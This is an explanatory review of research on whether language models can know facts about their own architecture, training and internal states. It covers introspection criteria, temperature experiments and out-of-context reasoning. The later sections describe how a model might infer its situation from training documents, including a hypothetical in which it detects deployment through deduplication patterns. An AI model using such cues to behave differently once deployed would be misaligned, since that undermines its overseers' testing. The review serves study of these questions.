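# Can Language Models Infer Facts About Their Own Architecture and Training?

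## What a model could know about itself, and from where

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Such models power assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and users often ask these assistants who made them, how large they are, when their training ended, or how they would act in some situation. A self-report is anything a model says about itself when asked, whether true or not. Many self-reports are true, but it is much less clear where the true ones come from, and whether any of them rest on information that only the model has access to. Early tests simply asked models about their architecture and training details, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) described the results as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that a right answer can have several different origins, and telling them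 apart takes some knowledge of how models work and how developers train them.

### Models and their training

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model uses the output of its last layer to compute a score zᵢ for each token i that could come next. The software converts these scores into probabilities, P(xₜ₊₁ = i | x₁, …, xₜ) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. It then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. At a low T, the software nearly always picks the most likely tokens. Raising T makes it pick unlikely tokens more often, so the text becomes more erratic.

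Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of similar blocks, or layers, through which the numbers for each token pass in turn. The smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) has 12 layers, and recent models have several times that. Each layer has two main parts. The first contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each gathering information from other tokens in the text. One head may learn to link pronouns to nouns while another follows grammar. The second part is a small network that processes each token separately. Some models replace this network with many alternative networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, has 256 experts in each layer.

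A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what its layers compute, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers the layers compute while processing a particular text, and they differ from token to token. A fact about the model may therefore be reflected in the weights, or only in the activations for the current text.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training makes it behave like one, usually first with example conversations and then with feedback on its answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The conversation stage of post-training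 uses the same method and is called supervised fine-tuning. According to van Duijn and colleagues, pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning one for a new task typically takes minutes to hours.

### Kinds of fact

"Self-knowledge" covers very different kinds of facts. The short essay *Architectural Introspection, Hardware Introspection* (Kind, 2025) separates four. Behavioural facts concern what the model would write, including in situations that have not arisen. For example, a model that tends to produce insecure code might be able to report this tendency. Facts about internal state concern the model's current activations. Architectural facts include the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision of the computation, and whether the model uses a mixture of experts. Hardware facts concern the chips the model runs on, their memory, and whether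 they are slowing down from heat.

Kind expected the list to have gaps, and training data is an obvious one. The texts a model learned from and its knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) are facts about its past. By the time anyone asks about them, only the texts' effect on the model's weights remains.

These facts also differ in how people can check them. Anyone who can run the model can check a claim about its behaviour, but checking a claim about activations requires access to the running computation. Architecture is public for open models and usually a trade secret for closed ones. Hardware is the hardest for the model itself to infer, since the same weights can run on different chips and produce much the same text. Kind finds it hard to imagine how information about the hardware would get into an answer. People are no better placed, as Kind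 also points out, since nobody discovered neurons by introspection.

### Four sources of a true self-report

The simplest source of a model's knowledge about itself is the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers place before each conversation. A model can repeat facts from this prompt without inferring them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reproduces the opening of the system prompt that GPT-4o returned in July 2025, which listed the model's name, its maker, a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and the current date.

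Developers can also train a model to answer questions about itself. One example is Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open-source kit for building a small chatbot. According to its documentation page *Custom identity*, the model has no information about itself by default. The developer writes a file of facts (name, creator, architecture, number of parameters, training cost), has another language model turn the file into about a thousand invented conversations, and adds these to the supervised fine-tuning data. The developer then checks the result with questions such as "How many parameters do you have?"

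An open model with public intermediate versions can show how much of a model's talk about itself enters at this stage. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked the probability of a stock disclaimer, one beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have", through the training of OLMo 2 1B. The probability was still near zero after four trillion tokens of pretraining, although the data contained the phrase. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then multiplied the probability by about 200.

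A second source is general knowledge of AI systems. Pretraining data includes papers, textbooks and code about language models, as *Taken out of context* (2023) notes, although the training objective is to predict human documents, not to make accurate statements about the model. Once a model represents itself as an AI assistant, it can apply what those documents say about AI assistants to itself. In an early case, a user prompted GPT-3.5 to print the source code at its own web address, and it invented code that called a language model with properties much like its own. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* takes this as a sign that the training data contained enough information about OpenAI for the model to make a plausible guess.

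Such guesses can become very detailed. Khadangi (2026), in *Another Blueprint In The Wall*, asked commercial models about the limits of their present architecture and the design they would prefer, and pressed for more detail in each turn. The models gave equations, dimensions and wiring diagrams, but gained no new evidence about their real design. Most of the components already appear in published research, so the models could have produced these designs without inside knowledge. A fluent, plausible self-report that has no connection with the fact it describes is usually called confabulation.

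A model can also use general knowledge to predict its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve models predict how often they would do things like give up a correct answer under pushback. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their measured behaviour at only 0.24. Their predictions about capable AI agents in general did about as well, at 0.28. Documents about people can mislead a model about itself. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, as a human poet might.

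The third source is evidence in the model's own outputs and in what it knows. A model that can recount events up to a certain spring and none later can reasonably place its knowledge cutoff around then. If its multiplication has been corrected many times, it can conclude that it multiplies badly. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) would not count this second inference as introspection, since another model could draw the same conclusion from the same record.

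Temperature is the standard test case. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to judge whether its temperature was high or low, and in some runs it reasoned correctly from the style of its own text. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting affects the text, which in turn affects the answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a patient who wakes up and announces a fever after reading a thermometer that someone else used on them. Their experiments support the comparison, since four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting. Models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence. Kind (2025), in *Raising the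 Bar for LLM Introspection*, describes how to mislead a model completely by running it at high temperature and writing a tame sentence into its reply, because the model will base its answer on that sentence.

The remaining source is the model's internal states, which an outsider who sees only text cannot read. Here the activations would shape the answer directly, without passing through written words. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) gives the example of asking which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the token "cat". A reader of the conversation could not ordinarily work out the answer, and with 256 experts, a blind guess would be right one time in 256. Geiping argues that models normally cannot answer such questions accurately because training never lets them observe their internal states. After Geiping trained several open models on questions whose correct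 answers came from the computation in progress, the models could report many of these states, though some, such as the share of routing weight that went to the top expert, appeared unlearnable.

Other facts may leave little or no trace in the model's computation. Temperature acts on the scores after the last layer has finished, as Kind observes, so the computation that produces those scores contains no trace of it. Details of how a provider serves the model do leave a faint trace, since small rounding differences can make the router choose a different expert. Geiping looked at cases where the choice changed depending on whether the model processed a request alone or with others. The trained models could name one of the two nearly tied experts, but they could only guess which one the router had picked.

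When a model uses general knowledge or its own outputs to report a fact about itself, it is inferring that fact from indirect evidence. Repeating a fact from its prompt or training is closer to reading or recall. A second model asked the same questions about the first (an outside model) could use all of these sources if it had the same prompt, documents and transcripts. Only internal states could give a model privileged access, which is the ability to report a fact about itself more accurately than an outside model with the same information.

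### One question, traced through each source

Kind's first example of an architectural question is "How many layers do you have?", which suits a comparison because the answer is a single number.

A model may know its layer count because someone supplied it. The opening lines of the GPT-4o prompt contain no layer count, but nanochat's sample file of facts lists about 570 million parameters and "depth 26", meaning 26 layers. A chatbot trained on conversations from that file could correctly answer 26. If the developer then built a 20-layer version and forgot to edit the file, the new chatbot would still answer 26, because the network's actual depth doesn't affect the answer. An agent with access to the machine it runs on might also find the number in a configuration file, but it would still be reading the number rather than inferring it.

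A model that has learned its own name and size can use general knowledge of similar models to estimate a figure such as its layer count. This can give it a plausible range and sometimes the right number, but designs vary, even within one company's line. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists 64 layers for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and no experts, and 48 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and uses experts. A model that assumed larger models have more layers would get the order of these two wrong.

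A model can learn much less about its depth from its own outputs, because a paragraph of text shows no obvious sign of how many layers produced it. The model might estimate its rough size from the tasks it can do, and then a plausible depth from that size, but each step loses precision, and anyone with the transcripts could make the same estimate.

As for internal states, every activation that reaches the output has passed through all the layers, and Kind thinks some architectural introspection is possible in theory. But a model can pass activations through 64 layers without counting them, and it rarely needs the total to predict the next token. Geiping's training method would not help either. It works for experts because the right answer changes from token to token, so the model has to use its current state to keep up. A model's layer count never changes, so training it to answer "64" would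 simply supply the answer as a constant. To test whether models can work out their depth from their own structure, an experimenter would need models of different depths, none of which had learned its depth from text, and would have to check whether their answers varied with depth.

### What a correct answer leaves open

If Qwen3.8-27B replied "64", it would be correct, but the reply would show almost nothing about where the number came from. The number might have been in the post-training data, or the model might have guessed it from similar models. Lindsey (2026) makes the same point in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, noting that a model may accurately describe itself as transformer-based because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its architecture.

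Such a report lacks what Lindsey calls grounding, which requires that the description would have changed if the internal fact had been different. An accurate report with this causal link counts as introspection in the basic sense, but Lindsey also requires, among other things, that the influence stay inside the model and not pass through text it has already written. This excludes the temperature judgements that Comșa and Shanahan accept. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means, but it matters in practice because if anyone could derive a report from the transcript, a developer could get the same information from an outside evaluator.

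Experimenters can rule out rival sources of self-knowledge one at a time, though the last is often hard to exclude. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines an experiment that fine-tuned models to make choices according to five hidden preferences. For each simulated decision-maker, the experimenters drew five random numbers between −100 and 100, one for the importance of each attribute, and trained the model on 5,000 choices that followed from them. The numbers never appeared in the training data. Because the preferences were random, the models could not guess them from general knowledge, and models without the fine-tuning indeed gave reports that were unrelated to the numbers (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). The models also could not infer the preferences from their own outputs, because the choices and the reports took place in separate conversations. Even so, an accurate report would have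 two possible explanations. The model might be monitoring how it decides, or it might be retrieving a description of the preferences that fine-tuning stored along with the preferences themselves.

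## How to tell privileged access from good guessing

A model that describes itself correctly may just be a good guesser, and one way to check is to see how well an outsider can guess the same thing. Psychologists have made this comparison with people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which word lists sometimes changed people's answers to later questions, and outside observers guessed which lists would do so. The observers' guesses were unrelated to the real effects but closely matched what the participants believed had influenced them. The participants seemed to be applying the same common-sense theories as everyone else.

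This comparison has given mixed results for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that models have privileged access in some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably or in all tasks. Some of the disagreement among researchers is about what the outsider may know and how much computing it may use.

### Three criteria

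Binder and colleagues set the first widely used standard. Under their definition, a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger outside model, given the first model's training data, does not. The outside model gets the training data so that it has the same access to anything developers taught the first model about itself. It has to be stronger because a weak model might fail from lack of ability rather than lack of access.

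Experimenters usually run a simpler version, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes as the standard test. They train a model on records of its own behaviour, train a second model on the same records, and ask both about new cases. The paper used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each to judge claims about its own behaviour and about the other's. Both times, the model judging the other's behaviour did as well as the model judging its own. Swapping the roles also controls for differences in ability, since a model that was simply better at the task would outperform the other in either role.

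Song and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses equal or less computation and is open to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The third party may even look inside the model, for instance with a probe, which is a small classifier that reads some property off the activations. A model has privileged access if it can report with little computation what an outsider could learn only through a computationally intensive probe, even if the report is not perfectly reliable. Only the amount of computation matters, so slow hardware on the outsider's side does not count in the model's favour. The criterion is hard to test because it covers every process open to such a third party. A single one that does equally well with no more computation is enough to refute a claim of introspection,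 but an experiment can only try those that someone has thought of.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, state the condition in terms of information theory. Let t be the text the model reads, h(t) the model's activations while reading it, and y the label the model has to report. The mutual information I(a; b) measures, in bits, how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. A task tests privileged access only if I(h(t); y) is high and I(t; y) is low. For a yes-or-no label with even odds, the ideal is one bit from the activations and zero from the text.

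Taken literally, the two halves of this condition conflict in an ordinary run of a model. The text and the fixed weights determine the activations, which determine the label, so the text cannot carry less information about the label than the activations do. The condition makes sense for an observer who does not know the weights. An encrypted message likewise determines its contents but is useless to a reader without the key. The condition holds literally when an experimenter alters the activations at random and leaves the text alone, because nothing in the text then shows whether the alteration took place.

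### What each control rules out

A careful experiment needs several comparisons because no single outside predictor covers every way of guessing well. In a hypothetical case, a model predicts whether it would fulfil or refuse each of 1,000 requests, and 84% of its predictions are right.

| Method of guessing (all figures invented) | Correct | Model's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model, forecasting its own behaviour | 84% | – |
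| Always answering "fulfil" | 70% | 14 |
| The same model, asked about AI assistants in general | 77% | 7 |
| An outside model trained on the same records | 80% | 4 |
| A closely similar outside model, trained the same way | 83% | 1 |

The model in the example fulfils 700 of the 1,000 requests, so anyone who always guesses the most common answer scores 70%. Without this baseline, readers can mistake a high score on a lopsided set of questions for self-knowledge.

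The next row controls for general knowledge. If the model does nearly as well when asked about AI assistants in general, most of its success doesn't depend on knowledge specific to itself. Models can guess this way even when asked about personal preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked open models to make choices for fictional characters, for example between washing machines, and then to state how much each feature had counted. All but the smallest model described their choices better than chance before any training on the characters' preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions, so they trained the models on randomly generated preferences.

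A related control is to ask the model about a different system. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and asked whether it detected an "injected thought". It often said yes. But when the pattern was added at certain layers, the model was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection. Its answers at those layers therefore reflected a tendency to say yes to such questions rather than detection. Lederman and Mahowald also asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one of the better settings, the model agreed in 16.3% of its coherent replies, still less often than it reported an injection in itself.

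Comparison with an outside model trained on the same records controls for whatever anyone could learn from the model's past behaviour. In the invented example, the model still leads by four points. Most of that lead disappears if the outside model is very similar, perhaps from the same developer and with much the same training data. Two such models tend to respond alike, so the outside model can use its own response to predict the other's. Such similarity can also produce an apparent advantage for self-report in real experiments.

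With a thousand requests, the sampling error on a score of 84% is about 1.2 points, so the remaining one-point lead, or ten requests, could easily be luck. The model may still have used its internal states. Both models might answer by working out what they themselves would do, in which case the outsider would succeed by using its own internal states. A tie with a very similar model shows only that the information was not exclusive to the first model.

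Relabelled tasks address a different problem, which arises when experimenters take the correct answers from the model's activations. Suppose they train a probe to separate moral from immoral sentences using the model's activations, then show the model some sentences with the probe's labels and ask it to label new ones. The model can do this by judging morality, without using any information about its activations. To prevent this, the experimenters shuffle the moral labels at random before training the probe. The new probe still measures a direction in the activations, but that direction no longer corresponds to anything in the meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues did this, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The control is strict, though, because a model might be able to report internal features that it uses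 and still fail on an arbitrary direction that it doesn't use.

Another way to remove clues from the text is to hold the text constant. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave a score after each turn. The only instruction about the score was to maximise it. The score rose when a probe rated the activations as more positive in sentiment in one condition, rose when the probe rated them as more negative in another, and was random in a third. Someone reading the conversation would see only the repeated sentence and the scores, and could not tell what the scores measured. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, the probe's ratings drifted upwards in all three conditions. Without the random condition, the rise under positive feedback would have looked like a model learning to control its own activations.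 Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied from model to model.

Results like these are easy to over-interpret, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) specifies which claim each outcome would justify. If a model reports a change to its activations more often when one has been made than in sham trials, but reconstructs the content no better than an outside observer could, the paper concludes only that the model is sensitive to disturbance.

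### The temperature experiments

The argument over sampling temperature shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of criterion. Comșa and Shanahan had good reasons for choosing temperature. People have no equivalent setting, so a model cannot simply imitate human descriptions of it. The user or developer sets it for each conversation, so the model cannot have memorised the value in training.

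Comșa and Shanahan tried several prompts before Gemini gave usable answers about its temperature. When they only asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. When they told it that it was a language model with such a setting, in their examples it answered correctly at a low temperature of 0.5 but gave a rambling reply with no clear verdict at 1.5. They got correct answers at both settings by asking Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote of hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". These were illustrations, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often the method worked.

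Their definition requires only an accurate report that the internal state helped to cause, so it does not matter to them that the state here affects the report through text anybody could read. They follow philosophers and psychologists who think that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. If that is right, privileged access is not essential to introspection in humans either.

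Song and colleagues replied with two experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the original Gemini models were no longer available. The first tested whether the models' verdicts depended on the temperature or only on the style. Each model wrote a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or one with no style specified, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The experimenters ran each combination three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per model. The requested style had a strong effect on the verdicts. The subject had a smaller effect, and three of the four models output "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

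The second experiment compared a model's judgments of its own temperature with those of outsiders, using sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. In self-reflection, a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature in the same reply. In within-model prediction, the same model judged the temperature in a new conversation, given the finished sentence and the requested style and subject. In across-model prediction, a different model made the same judgment from the same information. If models had privileged access, self-reflection should have been the most accurate, but it was not, and accuracy was no better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

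This is good evidence that the elephant method does not give a model privileged access to its temperature, but weaker evidence about models' access to themselves in general. About two thirds of the sentences came from prompts that asked for a particular style, which hid the clue that Comșa and Shanahan's method relies on, so all scores were low. Temperature may also be unusually difficult to detect from inside. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains that the model would have to compare each token in its text with the prediction it had made just before it, and detect whether unlikely tokens kept appearing. Its early layers can attend only to the early layers for previous tokens, where those predictions are still rough. Later layers have access to better predictions, but little computation remains in which to use them.

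Comșa and Shanahan also suggest that a model could reason about style in a hidden monologue before replying. For Song and colleagues, the monologue would make no difference, because a third party could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge the temperature from it in the same way.

### Is privileged access enough?

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that researchers often treat privileged access as necessary for introspection. This leaves open whether it is also sufficient. Song and colleagues define introspection without requiring any particular mechanism and judge it by its practical use.

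Singh and colleagues consider privileged access too weak a test for introspection. Everything a language model does is a computation over activations. When it labels a film review as positive, it reads the label off its activations, and nobody calls that introspection about sentiment. Answering a question about a hidden feature might require no more than this, and it looks special only because the observer cannot see the activations. They similarly argue that models trained to describe their own activations outperform other models at it because they already compute with those activations, while another model has to learn to translate them.

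They require a second-order process, meaning a computation that takes as its input a representation of another computation in the same system. Research on people gives some idea of what evidence for one would look like. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one is much better at knowing when they are wrong, and disrupting certain regions at the front of the brain can impair this ability without affecting performance on the task. The equivalent for a model would be an intervention that disrupts its reports about a behaviour but leaves the behaviour intact. Singh and colleagues argue that no purely behavioural test, however well controlled, could establish that a model has a second-order process.

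Lindsey similarly requires more than the model naming the right concept. If stimulating some activations makes a model say "I am thinking about love", the stimulation may only have made the word "love" more likely at that point in the sentence. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. To answer "yes", the model must have detected something about its state beyond the concept itself, although Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence. Singh and colleagues reply that a model sensitive to anything odd would also answer "yes", and some of the models they tested did report an injected thought when the oddity was in the prompt.

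Others think sensitivity to anomalies may be part of introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of a second-order computation, and that Lindsey's requirement excludes only a direct mapping from the disturbance to the answer. Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect an injection without identifying what was injected, and then guess something common, such as "apple". They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may detect that something is unusual but then make up an explanation.

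A similar disagreement arises when one internal feature drives both a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues treat the shared cause as evidence that the description is grounded, and they count an accurate, grounded report as introspection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* questions this view. You can answer whether you would say that Lincoln was the 14th president by thinking about Lincoln, without the second-order process of examining your beliefs. A model could answer many questions about itself in the same way. It might even answer them more accurately than an outside model wherever the two models' opinions differed, and so demonstrate privileged access without any second-order process. The essay also doubts that first-order and second-order processes can always be clearly separated, because one representation might serve both purposes.

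Ackerman prefers tests adapted from animal research, in which a model has to act on an internal state in some arbitrary way instead of describing it. Such tests would be harder to pass by repeating what people say about minds, though Singh and colleagues would still want to see the mechanism.

For a developer deciding whether to trust a particular kind of self-report, comparing the model with outsiders is more useful because it measures whether asking the model adds anything. The second-order question matters more for predicting whether a model that succeeds at one kind of self-report will succeed at others. A general ability to monitor its own processing might let a model report many kinds of fact. But *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that training on one introspective task may only teach a few attention heads to extract the information needed for that task. In that case,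 a model that passed one test could do no better than an outsider on the next.

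## Working out one's situation from documents in the training data

A model can learn a great deal about language models from the papers and code in its pretraining data, but it would still have to realise that the descriptions apply to itself. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues use the philosophical term "self-locating knowledge" for this realisation and ask how a model could acquire it.

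A user's question would rarely mention the relevant documents, so the model would have to use them without a reminder. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that were in the training data but are not in the prompt, without writing out intermediate steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined her birth in 1989 with the 1989 prize, because few texts would connect the two. Evans notes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model has reasoned or memorised the answer, so many experiments use invented facts.

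### How pretraining could reward self-knowledge

In an appendix they call speculative and possibly mistaken, Berglund and colleagues ask whether knowing that it is a language model could help a model predict its own pretraining data. If it could, training would tend to preserve that knowledge, as it does anything that improves next-token prediction. They imagine a dataset called "The Pile v5.1", named after a real public collection of training text. The dataset includes a paper about the nearly identical version 5.0 and the code used to collect and filter version 5.1.

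The paper and code might list what the developers left out, such as documents about people who had opted out, so the model could infer that its training data lacks that material. They might also give the dates between which the developers collected text from each of 200 sources. These dates are hard to infer from the documents alone because many documents are undated. If the developers stopped collecting text from a website in March, the model could use that date to infer that its training data contains no reports from that site of events in April.

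The most detailed example concerns duplicates. Suppose the developers removed any document that shared a run of 2,000 tokens with another, and the model is now reading one whose first 1,999 tokens match a document it has seen before. The next token must differ from the one that came next in the earlier document, because one more match would have led the developers to remove this document. Without that information, the earlier token would normally be the best guess. If the model would otherwise have given that token a probability of q, it can set this to zero and multiply the probability of every other token by 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.9, the predicted probability of the true next token rises tenfold, which reduces the prediction error at that position by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Such positions are rare, so the gain over a whole dataset would be small.

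The example comes from Pfau's *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* (2023), which describes how a model might come to use the rule. When the model sees a near-duplicate, it recalls both the earlier text and a description of the filtering, and follows the description as it would an instruction. After many such cases, it checks for duplicates whatever the text is about. The model could then learn something about its situation from this check, because a full-length repeat never occurs in training but may well occur after release. The scenario requires a model that reads each text once, remembers much of it, and sees many sequences that differ only at the crucial token. Pfau does not expect these conditions ever to hold exactly.

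A model might also learn the same rule without using any paper, from seeing many long matches end unexpectedly. One reader who replied to Pfau thought this more likely in the duplicates example, and Berglund and colleagues concede that such ordinary learning may always happen first. But they describe a case where it could not, in which many texts in the data are each followed by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text by a fixed procedure, and the code for that procedure appears elsewhere in the data. A model would need the code to predict the next hash, because past examples would not reveal it.

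None of these cases requires the model to know that it is a model. To use the duplicates rule, it has to know which dataset the current text belongs to, which is a fact about the text rather than about the model. Berglund and colleagues observe that a human researcher trying to predict the same dataset would also do better after reading the paper and the code.

Berglund and colleagues also argue from simplicity. As a model learns, it may build an increasingly coherent picture of the world, and that picture may eventually be simpler if it includes the fact that the model is a language model, even if this fact never improves a prediction. One clue is that most of the training documents come from online sources based in the United States in the 2020s, a tiny part of all the times and places in which people have used language. This skew makes sense if the documents were used to train a language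 model from that period. Berglund and colleagues compare this to science, where researchers usually keep a theory that implies some unobservable facts rather than complicate it to remove them.

However, the skew has a simpler description, "this is web text from the 2020s", which predicts the documents just as well without mentioning who or what is reading them. The argument doesn't establish whether a network would also infer that there is a reader, which depends on how networks generalise. Berglund and colleagues mention other possible clues, including transcripts in which people test what similar models know about themselves. They also suggest that a model might find text written by similar models unusually easy to predict, because it could use a form of introspection.

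### Acting on a description

Pretraining a model to test these ideas would have cost too much, so Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing ones. They invented seven chatbots with one task each. For instance, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on descriptions of these chatbots but no examples of their responses, then asked it how a particular chatbot would respond to a question. For Pangolin, the model had to reply in German, although the prompt didn't mention German.

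After training on 300 copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 different wordings from ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. The paraphrases also made the test more realistic, since real training data usually contains the same fact in many forms.

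Accuracy grew with model size too. When the training data also included examples of three other chatbots' responses, the smallest of four GPT-3 models averaged 10% on one version of the prompt and the largest 37%. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The largest model always produced the fixed reply of a chatbot called Quokka and gave the right antonym for Raccoon 70% of the time, but with this prompt it never answered in German for Pangolin. Some of the growth reflects general ability, because the smaller models also did worse when the instructions were in the prompt. Even the smaller models could recall the descriptions well, but they had more trouble acting on them.

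Most real training data is irrelevant to any one fact, and much of what it contains about AI systems is out of date or wrong. In this setting, accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up 80% of the fine-tuning data. To test the effect of unreliable text, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also showed which source was right. When a source called TechNews was right in 75% of those cases, GPT-3 gave the TechNews description for the other 20 chatbots 92% of the time. However, GPT-3 only had to recall the descriptions, which is easier than acting on them.

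A model working out its own situation would often have to combine facts from separate documents. In a harder version of the chatbot test, the prompt referred to Pangolin only as the assistant of a company called Latent. The model had to connect a document linking Latent to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9%.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, examined when such combinations fail. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact, and they could often say where Russ's spouse was born if they were allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance if the two facts came from separate fine-tuning documents, but they succeeded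 if both facts had appeared in the same document or if one came from pretraining.

Self-knowledge often takes this last form. For example, a model may learn its name in post-training and have to connect it with what it learned about AI systems in pretraining. This is difficult because most documents about a model appear after its developers have collected its training data, so the documents about AI systems in that data tend to describe its predecessors.

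Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine facts learned in training, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% and 18% correctly, rising to 60% and 34% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which lets a model do more computation before it answers. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

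### Inferring a fact that no document states

In the chatbot experiments, at least one document stated each fact outright, but training data might only imply a model's own situation. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that follows only from many examples taken together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the place in question, so that no nearby city would give it away, and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

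The experimenters trained ten models on 25,225 examples each, about 5,000 per place, and then asked what the places were, with none of the examples in the prompt. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use the answer to choose a typical food of the right country over foods from neighbouring countries, giving the correct food a probability of 57%. To check that the models weren't just naming famous cities, the experimenters measured how often the models gave the same answers when the labels were shuffled. The real scores were consistently higher.

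In another task, models were trained only on the results of single coin flips and had to infer the coin's bias. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities alone, the experimenters could tell which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Other models, trained on single inputs and outputs of a hidden function, could often write its definition in Python, at least for simple functions like x + 14.

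The models did worse when they were given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, and 200 examples helped little more than ten. Treutlein and colleagues take this as evidence that a fine-tuned model does not solve the puzzle by recalling its training examples when asked. It probably identified Paris during training. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but in 2024 the ability was still unreliable, and the researchers thought it unlikely to matter yet for safety.

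### From observed replies to a name

To identify itself, a model would have to start with its behaviour and look for a description that fits, the reverse of the Pangolin test. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots. Pangolin again answered in German, Albatross gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels. The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots, and asked the model for its name and how it behaved.

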